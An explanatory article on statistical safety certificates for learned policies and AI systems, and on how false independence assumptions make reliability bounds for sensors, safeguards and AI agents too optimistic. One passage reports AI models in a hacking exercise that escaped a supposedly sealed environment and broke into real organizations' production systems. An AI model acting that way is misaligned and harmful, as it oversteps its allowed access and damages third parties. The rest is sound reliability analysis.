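# How safety certificates fail when their structural assumptions are wrong

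## What does a safety certificate for a learned policy promise, and what does it assume?

A safety certificate for a learned policy gives an upper bound on how often the policy fails, states the confidence in that bound, and lists the assumptions under which it holds. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as how hard a car brakes when the car ahead slows down, which dose a patient gets, or which command a software agent runs next. Engineers write some policies by hand, but a learned policy comes from data or trial and error. It is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read, so the people who deploy it need another reason to trust it in situations they never tried.

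The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is already a structural assumption. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

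Whoever writes the certificate decides what counts as a failure. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for accepting or rejecting a policy bought from an outside vendor, counts an episode as failed if the policy either doesn't complete its task or exceeds a set safety-cost budget. Both conditions are necessary. One of the paper's simulated car policies completed its task in all 10,000 test episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5 percent of them. The task condition is needed because a policy that ended every episode immediately would have a perfect safety record but be useless.

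With failure defined, a certificate has this form:

> With confidence 1 − δ, the policy's failure probability is at most ε, provided that assumptions A hold.

Here ε is the bound on the failure rate, and δ is the risk that lucky test data produced a bound that is too low. The confidence level describes the method, not the particular policy. If a laboratory issued many certificates at 95 percent confidence, and the assumptions held every time, at most about one in twenty would have a bound below the true failure rate.

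The term "policy certificate" goes back to *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019), in which a learning algorithm issues two things before each episode: an interval for its expected total reward and a bound on how far it could fall short of the best possible policy. A doctor, for example, could then step in when the numbers looked poor. These certificates concern average reward rather than failures, but they have the same form as a safety certificate. So do the "probably approximately correct" guarantees surveyed in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Neither word refers to the assumptions A. Steier warns practitioners to check A before using any of the results, because applying a guarantee for one class of models to a network outside that class can produce misleading confidence.

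### A certificate in numbers

The simplest certificate comes from running the policy $N$ times and seeing no failure. If the policy fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^N$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance has sunk to δ:

$$(1-p)^N = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - \delta^{1/N}.$$

With 3,000 clean runs and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. A policy with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

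After $N$ trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A series of 30 operations without complications is compatible with a complication rate of nearly 10 percent. Robot evaluations often have about as few trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the bound as 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50.

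An evaluator can still certify a policy that fails in some test episodes, but must run more of them. GS and colleagues calculated that certifying a failure rate of at most 5 percent at 90 percent confidence takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does, 306 if ten do and 2,275 if a hundred do.

This calculation multiplies $(1-p)$ by itself $N$ times, which is valid only if the runs are independent and each has the same $p$. The result applies to deployment only if deployment has that $p$ too. Suppose one laboratory draws 3,000 fresh situations, and another replays 30 situations a hundred times each on a policy that always reacts the same way to a given situation. Both see 3,000 clean runs and can write "1 in 1,000" on the certificate, but the second laboratory has evidence about only 30 situations, which supports a bound of 9.5 percent.

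### Structural assumptions

Some assumptions concern the value of a number, for instance that a sensor's error stays below two centimetres. A structural assumption concerns which things depend on which. Three kinds matter most for learned policies:

- Components fail independently. A developer has two filters that each miss 1 unsafe command in 100, and claims that both together miss 1 in 10,000.
- The environment factorizes, meaning that it splits into parts with few links between them. A model of a production line lets each machine affect only the machines next to it.
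- Test runs are independent draws from deployment conditions. A carmaker treats 3,000 test trips as a random sample of the trips its customers will take.

Two events are independent when knowing that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so that $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B)$. They are conditionally independent given a third fact $C$ when the same holds once $C$ is known, so that $P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$. The two properties are easy to confuse, and the difference can be large. Suppose a car has two sensors and one day in ten is foggy. On foggy days each sensor fails half the time, regardless of what the other does, and on clear days neither fails. The sensors are then independent given the weather, but not independent overall. Each fails on 5 percent of days, so an engineer who multiplies those probabilities would expect both to fail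 on 0.25 percent of days. They actually both fail on 2.5 percent of days, because a tenth of days are foggy and both sensors fail on a quarter of those.

Reliability bounds for chains of AI agents are conditional. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined bounds that multiply the reliability of each agent in a pipeline. Multiplying is valid if the second agent's success does not depend on what happened inside the first, once the first has handed over its work in proper form. They describe this condition as "routinely stated and rarely tested", a criticism they also apply to the first version of their own framework.

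Factorization means writing a joint probability as a product of terms that each involve only a few variables. Full independence is the extreme case, with one variable per term. A factored MDP is a milder case, in which the transition probabilities are a product over parts of the state.

### Why anyone assumes structure

The reason is mostly the number of probabilities to specify. For ten variables with ten values each, a table with a probability for every joint state has $10^{10}$ entries. If the variables are independent, ten tables with ten entries each specify the same distribution, for a total of 100 entries.

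The saving survives when the parts do interact, as long as each interacts with only a few others. The production line is the example that Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, used to motivate the idea. Give it ten machines with ten states each. Without structure, a table from every state of the line to every possible next state has $10^{20}$ entries for each action. If a machine's next state depends only on itself and its direct neighbours, 82,000 entries are enough. In general, as *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) notes, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, while the factored description grows only polynomially. (It is still exponential in the number of variables that any one part depends on, so the trick needs sparse links.)

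The same counting applies to data. In the worst case, a learner that knows nothing about the structure needs a number of steps at least proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. For $10^{10}$ states, at one step per second, that is more than 300 years per action. Osband and Van Roy proved that with a known factored structure, regret (the reward lost while learning) scales with the size of the short tables instead. So structure often makes a certificate feasible, and a rule against structural assumptions would leave most large systems without one.

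Some guarantees are impossible without assumptions. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that samples alone cannot certify that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1, even in an MDP with three states. Suppose the only transition into the target has a tiny probability $q$. Until that transition appears in the data, the samples look exactly like samples from an MDP in which the target is never reached. If $q$ is one in a million, seeing the transition with 95 percent confidence takes about three million samples, and since the evaluator does not know $q$, no sample size fixed in advance is safe. The paper gets around this by assuming a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. This assumption is about a number rather than about structure, but it still comes from outside the data. The zero-failure bound avoids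 the problem because it is a weaker guarantee, which allows a failure rate of ε and therefore leaves room for events too rare to have appeared in the samples.

### Sampling error and structural error

A bound can be wrong because of sampling error, which comes from evaluating too few cases, or structural error, which comes from a false structural assumption in the formula behind the bound. Sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of cases, so four times the data halves it. More data of the same kind does not reduce structural error.

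An engineer tests each of the two sensors separately, computes an upper bound on its failure rate at 95 percent confidence, and multiplies the two bounds to limit how often both fail together. Suppose each sensor fails on exactly 5 percent of days in every test.

| Test days per sensor | Upper bound for one sensor | Resulting bound on both failing | True rate of both failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.6% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
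| 100 | 10.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 0.29% | 2.5% |

With 20 days of data, the certificate is true, but only because it is vague. With 100 days it is false, and with 10,000 days it looks very precise but is wrong by a factor of nearly nine. The engineer learned each sensor's own failure rate to a fraction of a percentage point, but the data contain nothing about joint failures because the engineer relied on the independence assumption for those.

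Statisticians call the engineer's situation misspecification, which means that the true world lies outside the set of worlds the certificate allows for. That set contains every pair of failure rates, but only worlds in which the sensors fail independently. More data identify the best-fitting world in the set more precisely, but that world is still not the true one. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved a version of this for reliability bounds that rest on a fitted model of how components depend on each other. When the model is wrong in a way that cannot be detected from its own measurements, the gap between model and truth stays constant while the allowance for sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Past some sample size, the interval lies entirely on the wrong side of the true value, and a reader cannot tell this from the interval itself.

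The same mistake has occurred in national surveys. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination among Indian adults in 2021 with figures from the national vaccination portal. The larger survey, with a typical sample of 25,000, was off by 37 percent on average. The smaller one, with a designed sample of about 2,700, was off by 14 percent. Simple random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points, so sampling error explains almost none of either discrepancy. The usual margin of error assumes that being in the sample is unrelated to being vaccinated, and a larger sample doesn't make that assumption true.

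### Correct proofs of false certificates

Proving a certificate valid means proving that if A holds, the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. Even when a computer has checked every line of the proof, the bound can be false for the actual system if A is false there, because the theorem only covers cases where A holds.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) makes this point about software with the example of a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen. Smith argued that a proof of correctness would not have helped. Such a proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but people write both using the same model of the world, so the proof would not have accounted for the moon either. Smith wanted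 computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Newer proof techniques do not close the gap between what is proved and what safety requires. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short, checkable proof to each consequential action of an AI agent, but concedes that the proof covers only the condition someone encoded, which may not match what safety requires. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on agents that write software, argues that the gap can be closed with certainty only where people have put explicit bounds on both what they want and the world in which the system runs. In one of its cases, Anthropic's Claude models were doing hacking exercises in an environment that they were told in their prompts had no internet access. The structural assumption that nothing inside the environment could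 affect systems outside it was false. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, a misconfiguration let the models reach the internet, and they got into the production systems of three real organizations, which they treated as part of the exercise.

Simulation does not solve the problem, as Smith also saw, because a simulator is itself built from the model. But it can show how much a certificate depends on a given assumption. GS and colleagues ran one policy for 10,000 simulated episodes of a navigation task, found that it failed in 2.9 percent of them, and certified a failure rate of at most 3.3 percent. Then they added random noise to the policy's observations, scaled to 5 percent of the range of each reading, and the same policy failed in 39 percent of episodes. The first calculation was correct for a world with perfect sensors. When they instead added noise twice as large to the policy's actions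 and left its observations unchanged, it failed in 3.0 percent of episodes, which is within the original bound.

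## When does a false independence assumption make a certificate unsafe?

A false independence assumption can make a certificate too optimistic or too cautious, depending on how the components fit together and whether they tend to fail on the same cases. A redundant system, such as two filters that can each block an unsafe command, fails only if all its parts fail. A series system, such as one agent that writes a payment order and another that sends it, fails if any part does.

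### Two components

Let $F_1$ be 1 if the first component fails on a given case and 0 if it works, and define $F_2$ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $F_1F_2$ is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of joint failure. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and rearranging that definition gives

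$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(F_1, F_2).$$

An engineer who multiplies two components' failure rates to get their joint failure rate assumes that the covariance between their failures is zero. If the components tend to fail on the same cases, the covariance is positive and the joint failure rate is higher than the product. A redundant system fails when both components fail, so the certificate understates the system's failure rate and is unsafe.

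A series system works only if both components work, and the same covariance appears in that probability:

$$P(\text{both work}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + \mathrm{Cov}(F_1, F_2).$$

Here a positive covariance makes the certificate conservative. When failures coincide, they spoil fewer cases in total, so the system fails less often than the product implies.

Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For two components with the same failure rate $p$ and correlation $\rho$, the covariance is $\rho\,p(1-p)$. Take two safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time:

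| | Independent | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail (a redundant system fails) | 0.01% | 0.109% |
| At least one fails (a series system fails) | 1.99% | 1.89% |

The covariance is 0.00099 in both rows, but it makes the redundant system fail about eleven times as often and the series system about 5 percent less often. The correlation of 0.1 is weak compared with the 0.47 between the two car sensors in the fog, or the 0.92 that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured between two agents running the same language model.

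The relative error grows as the components get better. Joint failure exceeds the product by a factor of $1 + \rho(1-p)/p$, which is large when $p$ is small. Suppose a developer cuts both safeguards' failure rates tenfold, to one in 1,000, and the correlation stays at 0.1. Joint failures become about eleven times rarer, at about one in 10,000, instead of a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, as they would if the safeguards were independent.

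People still multiply the two safeguards' failure rates because testing the pair takes far more tests. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that one safeguard fails at most 1 percent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that both fail together at most once in 10,000 cases takes nearly 30,000 tests without a joint failure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) rejects this shortcut for software. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands can't be assumed to fail together only once in a million, so someone has to measure how often the pair fails.

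With three or more components in series, the product can be unsafe too, even if every pair is positively correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that in a series system "dependence only helps", which is true of two components. Their own general formula adds up covariances between each component's success and the joint success of all the components after it, and some of those can be negative when every pairwise covariance is positive. Take three components that each work half the time, and suppose that any two of them work together 26 percent of the time, slightly more than the 25 percent under independence. All three might still work together only 2 percent of the time, while the product is 12.5 percent. (This happens if exactly two work in 72 percent of cases and none in the remaining 26 percent.)

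### Why separately built components fail together

Having separate teams build components without talking to each other does not guarantee that the components will fail independently. Designers of critical software tried this approach in N-version programming, where several teams write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that it does not ensure independent failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

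Their argument starts from all the programs that teams might have written to the specification. Call the share of those programs that fail on input $x$ the difficulty of that input, $\theta(x)$. If two teams work independently, their programs are two independent draws from this population, and both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

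An engineer who multiplies the two programs' average failure probabilities gets the squared average. The probability that both fail is higher than this by the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. So the programs are independent given the input but not overall, just as the sensors were independent given the weather. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

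Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that both land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The difference is tiny because the difficulty hardly varies. It varies much more in an example from Littlewood and colleagues, where 99 percent of demands are so easy that no program fails on them, while on the rest between 10 and 70 percent of programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of demands. If failures were independent, both programs in a random pair would fail on 0.0034 percent of demands. They both fail on 0.37 percent, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

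The variance also changes how many versions a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, in which only a tenth of the programs fail on even the hardest inputs. A majority vote among five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, where independence predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, where independence predicts five. Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time.

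The proof also applies to programs that people didn't write, such as neural networks. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points are independent draws from a population, so if some situations are harder than others, their joint failure rate will exceed the product of their individual failure rates.

The theorem, however, describes averages over the population of programs. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, and then its programs fail together less often than the product of their failure probabilities. The variance is also hard to estimate, because measuring the difficulty of an input takes many independently developed programs. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the average error but rarely its size. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which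 testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's teams all draw from the same population, so what is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this condition. If the developer makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or test regimes, each method has its own difficulty function, and

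$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the second coin reacts to the conditions in the opposite way, with probability 0.6 where the first has 0.4, both land tails with probability 0.24, less than the product, 0.25. A redundant system built like this would be safer than the product suggests.

It is hard to see how a certificate could rely on negative covariance. Twelve years later, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Littlewood and Miller did find one negative correlation in experimental data, but the later review calls the case contrived, and detecting it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, more than any real project has.

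Using different methods is still a good idea on average. Since $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. But it can do worse than the better of those two. If B produces much less reliable programs than A, two A programs may be safer, even when the methods are very different. Majority voting among three programs is less predictable, because in some constructed cases three different methods do worse than one method used three times.

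### The beta factor

Plant engineers usually describe dependence with one number instead of a difficulty function. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the beta-factor model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and consider it perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. A common-cause failure is one in which several components fail because of a shared cause. Two pressure sensors might both fail because the pipe they draw from is blocked, or because the same technician miscalibrated them. The beta factor β is the share of a component's failures that are of this kind. For two components that each fail with probability $p$ when needed,

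$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx [(1-\beta)p]^2 + \beta p.$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, this gives 0.108 percent, almost the same as a correlation of 0.1. The common-cause term $\beta p$ exceeds the independent term when β is larger than about $p$, so for reliable components nearly all of the risk comes from the small share of failures that have a common cause.

The model assumes that every common cause disables all the redundant components at once, so adding more components doesn't change $\beta p$. This is pessimistic if real causes often leave some components working, but it keeps an engineer from claiming arbitrarily high reliability by adding more copies.

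β often comes from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has 37 questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and training. The answers give a β of 0.5 to 5 percent for the units that process signals and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores look somewhat arbitrary. For two sensors that each fail 1 percent of the time, increasing β from 1 to 10 percent raises the joint failure rate from 0.02 to 0.11 percent, so the checklist alone can change the certified figure more than fivefold. These ranges are for plant equipment. Two copies of a deterministic program that receive the same inputs always fail together, so their β is 100 percent.

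### Bounds that hold under any dependence

An evaluator who does not want to guess a β or a correlation can ask for a bound that holds however the components depend on each other. Such bounds exist, and they are named after Fréchet and Hoeffding. If $m$ components succeed with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i q_i - (m-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i q_i.$$

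The lower bound holds because the probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual failure probabilities. The bound is exact when no two failures happen together, so nobody can improve on it without further information.

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that this floor is often zero. It is zero whenever the average success rate of the $m$ components is at most $1 - 1/m$. Four components that each succeed 75 percent of the time get a certified reliability of 0, and ten components need an average above 90 percent to get a floor above zero. This is a serious problem for today's AI agents, which often fail. For very reliable components in series, however, the floor is only slightly below the product of their success rates. With four components at 99 percent, the floor is 96 percent and the product is 96.06 percent.

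The bound is useless for showing that redundancy helps, however reliable each safeguard is. Two safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time might fail on exactly the same cases, so the bound on joint failure is 1 percent, the same as for one safeguard alone.

### Fitting a model of the dependence

If the components have run on the same tasks, the evaluator knows how often each pair succeeds together and can fit a dependence model to those rates. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian copula, which gives each component a hidden score on every task. The score combines a factor shared by all components with the component's own random variation, and the component succeeds if its score clears a threshold. The evaluator sets the thresholds to match the individual success rates and the weight of the shared factor to match the pairwise rates, then uses the fitted model to calculate the probability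 that all components succeed.

This looks like a sensible compromise, but that last probability depends on the shape of the model as well as on the data. To prove the point, Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a "witness", an explicit distribution that has the same individual and pairwise success rates as a Gaussian model but differs from it when all three components are considered together:

| | Gaussian model | Witness |
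|---|---|---|
| A given component succeeds | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| A given pair both succeed | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All three succeed | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Exactly two succeed | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Exactly one succeeds | 18.5% | 0% |
| None succeeds | 20.4% | 26.5% |

In the witness, a component never succeeds alone. This property involves all three components together, so no amount of data on pairs can reveal it. An evaluator with only pairwise data would fit the Gaussian model perfectly and certify about 39 percent, while the true reliability is 33 percent. The model also understates the chance that all three fail by the same 6.2 percentage points, so it is too optimistic about a redundant system as well as a series one. Multiplying the individual success probabilities would have been safe for the series system here, because $0.6^3$ is 21.6 percent, which is below the true reliability.

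Bhardwaj and colleagues then simulated how the certificate changes with more data. They drew samples from the witness, fitted the Gaussian model, and computed a 95 percent lower bound by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times to see how much the estimate varies. They repeated this 200 times at each sample size and counted how often the bound was at or below the true reliability, which should happen about 95 percent of the time if the method is valid.

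| Sample size | Data from the witness | Data from the Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The right-hand column shows that the method works when the model is true. (An earlier version of the paper reported a collapse with data drawn from the Gaussian model itself. That design cannot produce one, and a later version corrected the error.) The left-hand column shows the same structural error as the two-sensor example. The theorem behind the simulation implies that the coverage of any such bound tends to zero as the sample grows whenever the fitted model errs on the optimistic side. If the model errs on the pessimistic side, the bound is safe but lower than necessary.

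### Searching all the distributions that fit

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead keep the pairwise data and drop the model. With $m$ components there are $2^m$ possible patterns of success and failure, and a joint distribution gives each pattern a probability. For four components there are 16 unknown probabilities, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They must also match the measured rates. For example, the probabilities of all patterns in which components 1 and 2 both succeed must add up to the measured rate at which those two succeed together. A computer then searches the distributions that satisfy these conditions for the one with the lowest probability that every component succeeds. Because the conditions and the target are all sums of the unknowns, this is a linear program, which can be solved exactly.

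The measured rates have sampling error, so each gets a confidence interval instead of a single value. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95 percent confidence, every interval contains its true rate. When they all do, the true distribution is among those the computer searches, so the minimum it finds cannot be higher than the true reliability. In the simulations, the minimum was at or below the true reliability in all 1,600 runs, including every run on the witness.

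The tradeoff is that the method can certify a success rate below the actual one. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to four agents running the same language model on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3 percent. Using the four individual success rates and the six rates at which pairs succeed together, the method certified a minimum of 24.55 percent. Adding the four rates for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.16 percent on the same data.

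Most of the remaining shortfall is sampling error. If the pairwise rates were known exactly, they would confine the reliability to between 50.8 and 55.7 percent, and the three-way rates would narrow that to between 52.7 and 53.4 percent. More tasks would therefore raise this floor towards the true reliability, whereas more data made the Gaussian certificate worse. The witness is a worst case found by optimization, but for these four agents, a model that matched the pairwise rates exactly could have been off by at most 5 percentage points.

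The linear program is most useful when nobody has run the complete system. Here all four agents had worked on the same tasks, so an evaluator could have counted the tasks on which all four succeeded, which gives a floor of about 50 percent. That count is valid only if the components ran together, and the table of results isn't enough to tell whether they did. The paper's software therefore uses the linear program unless the user states that the complete system was run.

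The number of patterns doubles with each component, so a pipeline of fifty components would have about $10^{15}$ unknowns. With only two safeguards the calculation is easy, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed, because the only pairwise rate to measure is the joint failure rate. Certifying that this rate is at most one in 10,000 still takes nearly 30,000 tests in which both safeguards run.

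## How often do components built or run by AI fail together?

Programs, AI agents and neural networks that do the same job fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when different companies built them. Experiments that counted joint failures found from about twice to more than 150 times as many as independent failures would produce. Mixing different models usually reduces joint failures, but not to the level an engineer would calculate by multiplying each component's failure rate.

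### The same program in 1986 and 2026

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in which 27 students at two American universities wrote the same program without discussing it. The program, part of a hypothetical missile defence system, read radar points, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

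Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that two or more programs would have failed together on 127 inputs if failures were independent. They did so on 1,255. At least three programs failed on more than half of those inputs, and eight failed together on two of them.

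Programs written at different universities still failed together. One from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict about two if they had failed independently. About half of the faults in the code involved more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a line, some students remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

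Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment is limited because it covers one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code on their own. They combined 23 models from five companies with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests.

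| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more fail, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Excess in standard deviations | 100.5 | 29.2 |

In 2026, joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number instead of ten times, mostly because one program raised the expected number. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts. Within a single language, the excess is about 17-fold for Python, 85-fold for Rust and 155-fold for Pascal.

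Among the 21 agents' programs that failed at all, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on identical sets of inputs. That is possible only if sixteen programs failed on the same set. Those sixteen include programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents. The 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex never failed.

Most of the shared failures come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle also covers them. Ron and colleagues trace most errors to "weaknesses in the specification", which describes this one poorly because the condition is clear, though hard. A smaller group of failures does come from an ambiguity, because the specification leaves open which of two equivalent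 ways to measure an angle a program should use. With rounded numbers, the two can disagree in borderline cases, and these programs failed because they used a different method from the reference program.

A clearer specification would remove the second problem but not the first. The geometry mistake fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programs fail together because some inputs are harder for everyone. At least a third of the 48 programs fail on the inputs where all sixteen fail, and almost none fail on other inputs.

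The repetition still covers only one specification. Ron and colleagues also generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they cannot tell whether a difference between two models is lasting or due to luck in a single run.

### What a majority vote gains

Redundancy can help even when failures are far from independent. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469.

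Much of this gain comes from outvoting the one bad program. The other 47 programs average 173 failures, compared with 387 for all 48. A vote corrects a failure that only one of the three programs has. But a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the sixteen programs with identical failures, and in those groups the vote corrects none of the failures those programs share.

If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, an average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs out of the million. Voting would then have reduced failures more than a thousandfold, but it reduced them only threefold. A developer could still reasonably use the vote, but a certificate that assumed independence would understate the average group's failure rate by a factor of more than 400.

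Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall on a much wider range of problems. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests, and had the remaining programs vote in groups of three or five. A group succeeded on a problem if its majority passed every test. The success rate was 88 percent for single programs, 90 percent for groups of three and 91 percent for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44 percent.

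Nogueira and colleagues calculated how often components would fail together if their failures were independent, treating all tests for a problem as equally hard. They list this as a limitation, because differences in difficulty can make failures coincide. But their calculation is the right comparison for judging a certificate, because an engineer who multiplies overall failure rates also ignores those differences.

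Voting can also be worse than using the best component alone. The best pair of models in that experiment succeeded 97 percent of the time, but one of the two, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, succeeded 98 percent by itself. The gap was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many of them shared.

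### Which differences between components help

Developers who want components to fail separately can vary the model, the company that made it, the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues compared three of these by calculating how much of the improvement available under independence each kind of group achieved:

| What the three programs share or vary | All the same | At least two different |
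|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model had the largest effect. All twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with more copies of themselves. Changing the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. The gain also depended on which models were combined. GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59 percent of the available improvement in groups of three and 69 percent in groups of five, while one pair of weak models did worse with five programs than its members did alone.

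Test results can make programs look more diverse than they are. In one problem that Nogueira and colleagues inspected by hand, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of them came from a single misunderstanding. The programs used only totals, such as the size of a grid, but the answer depended on how the grid's cells were arranged. On a different set of tests, such programs might fail together much more often.

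The experiment used contest problems with precise specifications and left out the largest frontier models because of cost. Nogueira and colleagues argue that clear, self-contained problems should be a best case for independence, since vague requirements give programs more ways to fail together. Their point about ambiguity seems plausible, but they selected problems of medium difficulty, and the size of the effect could be quite different on easier or harder work.

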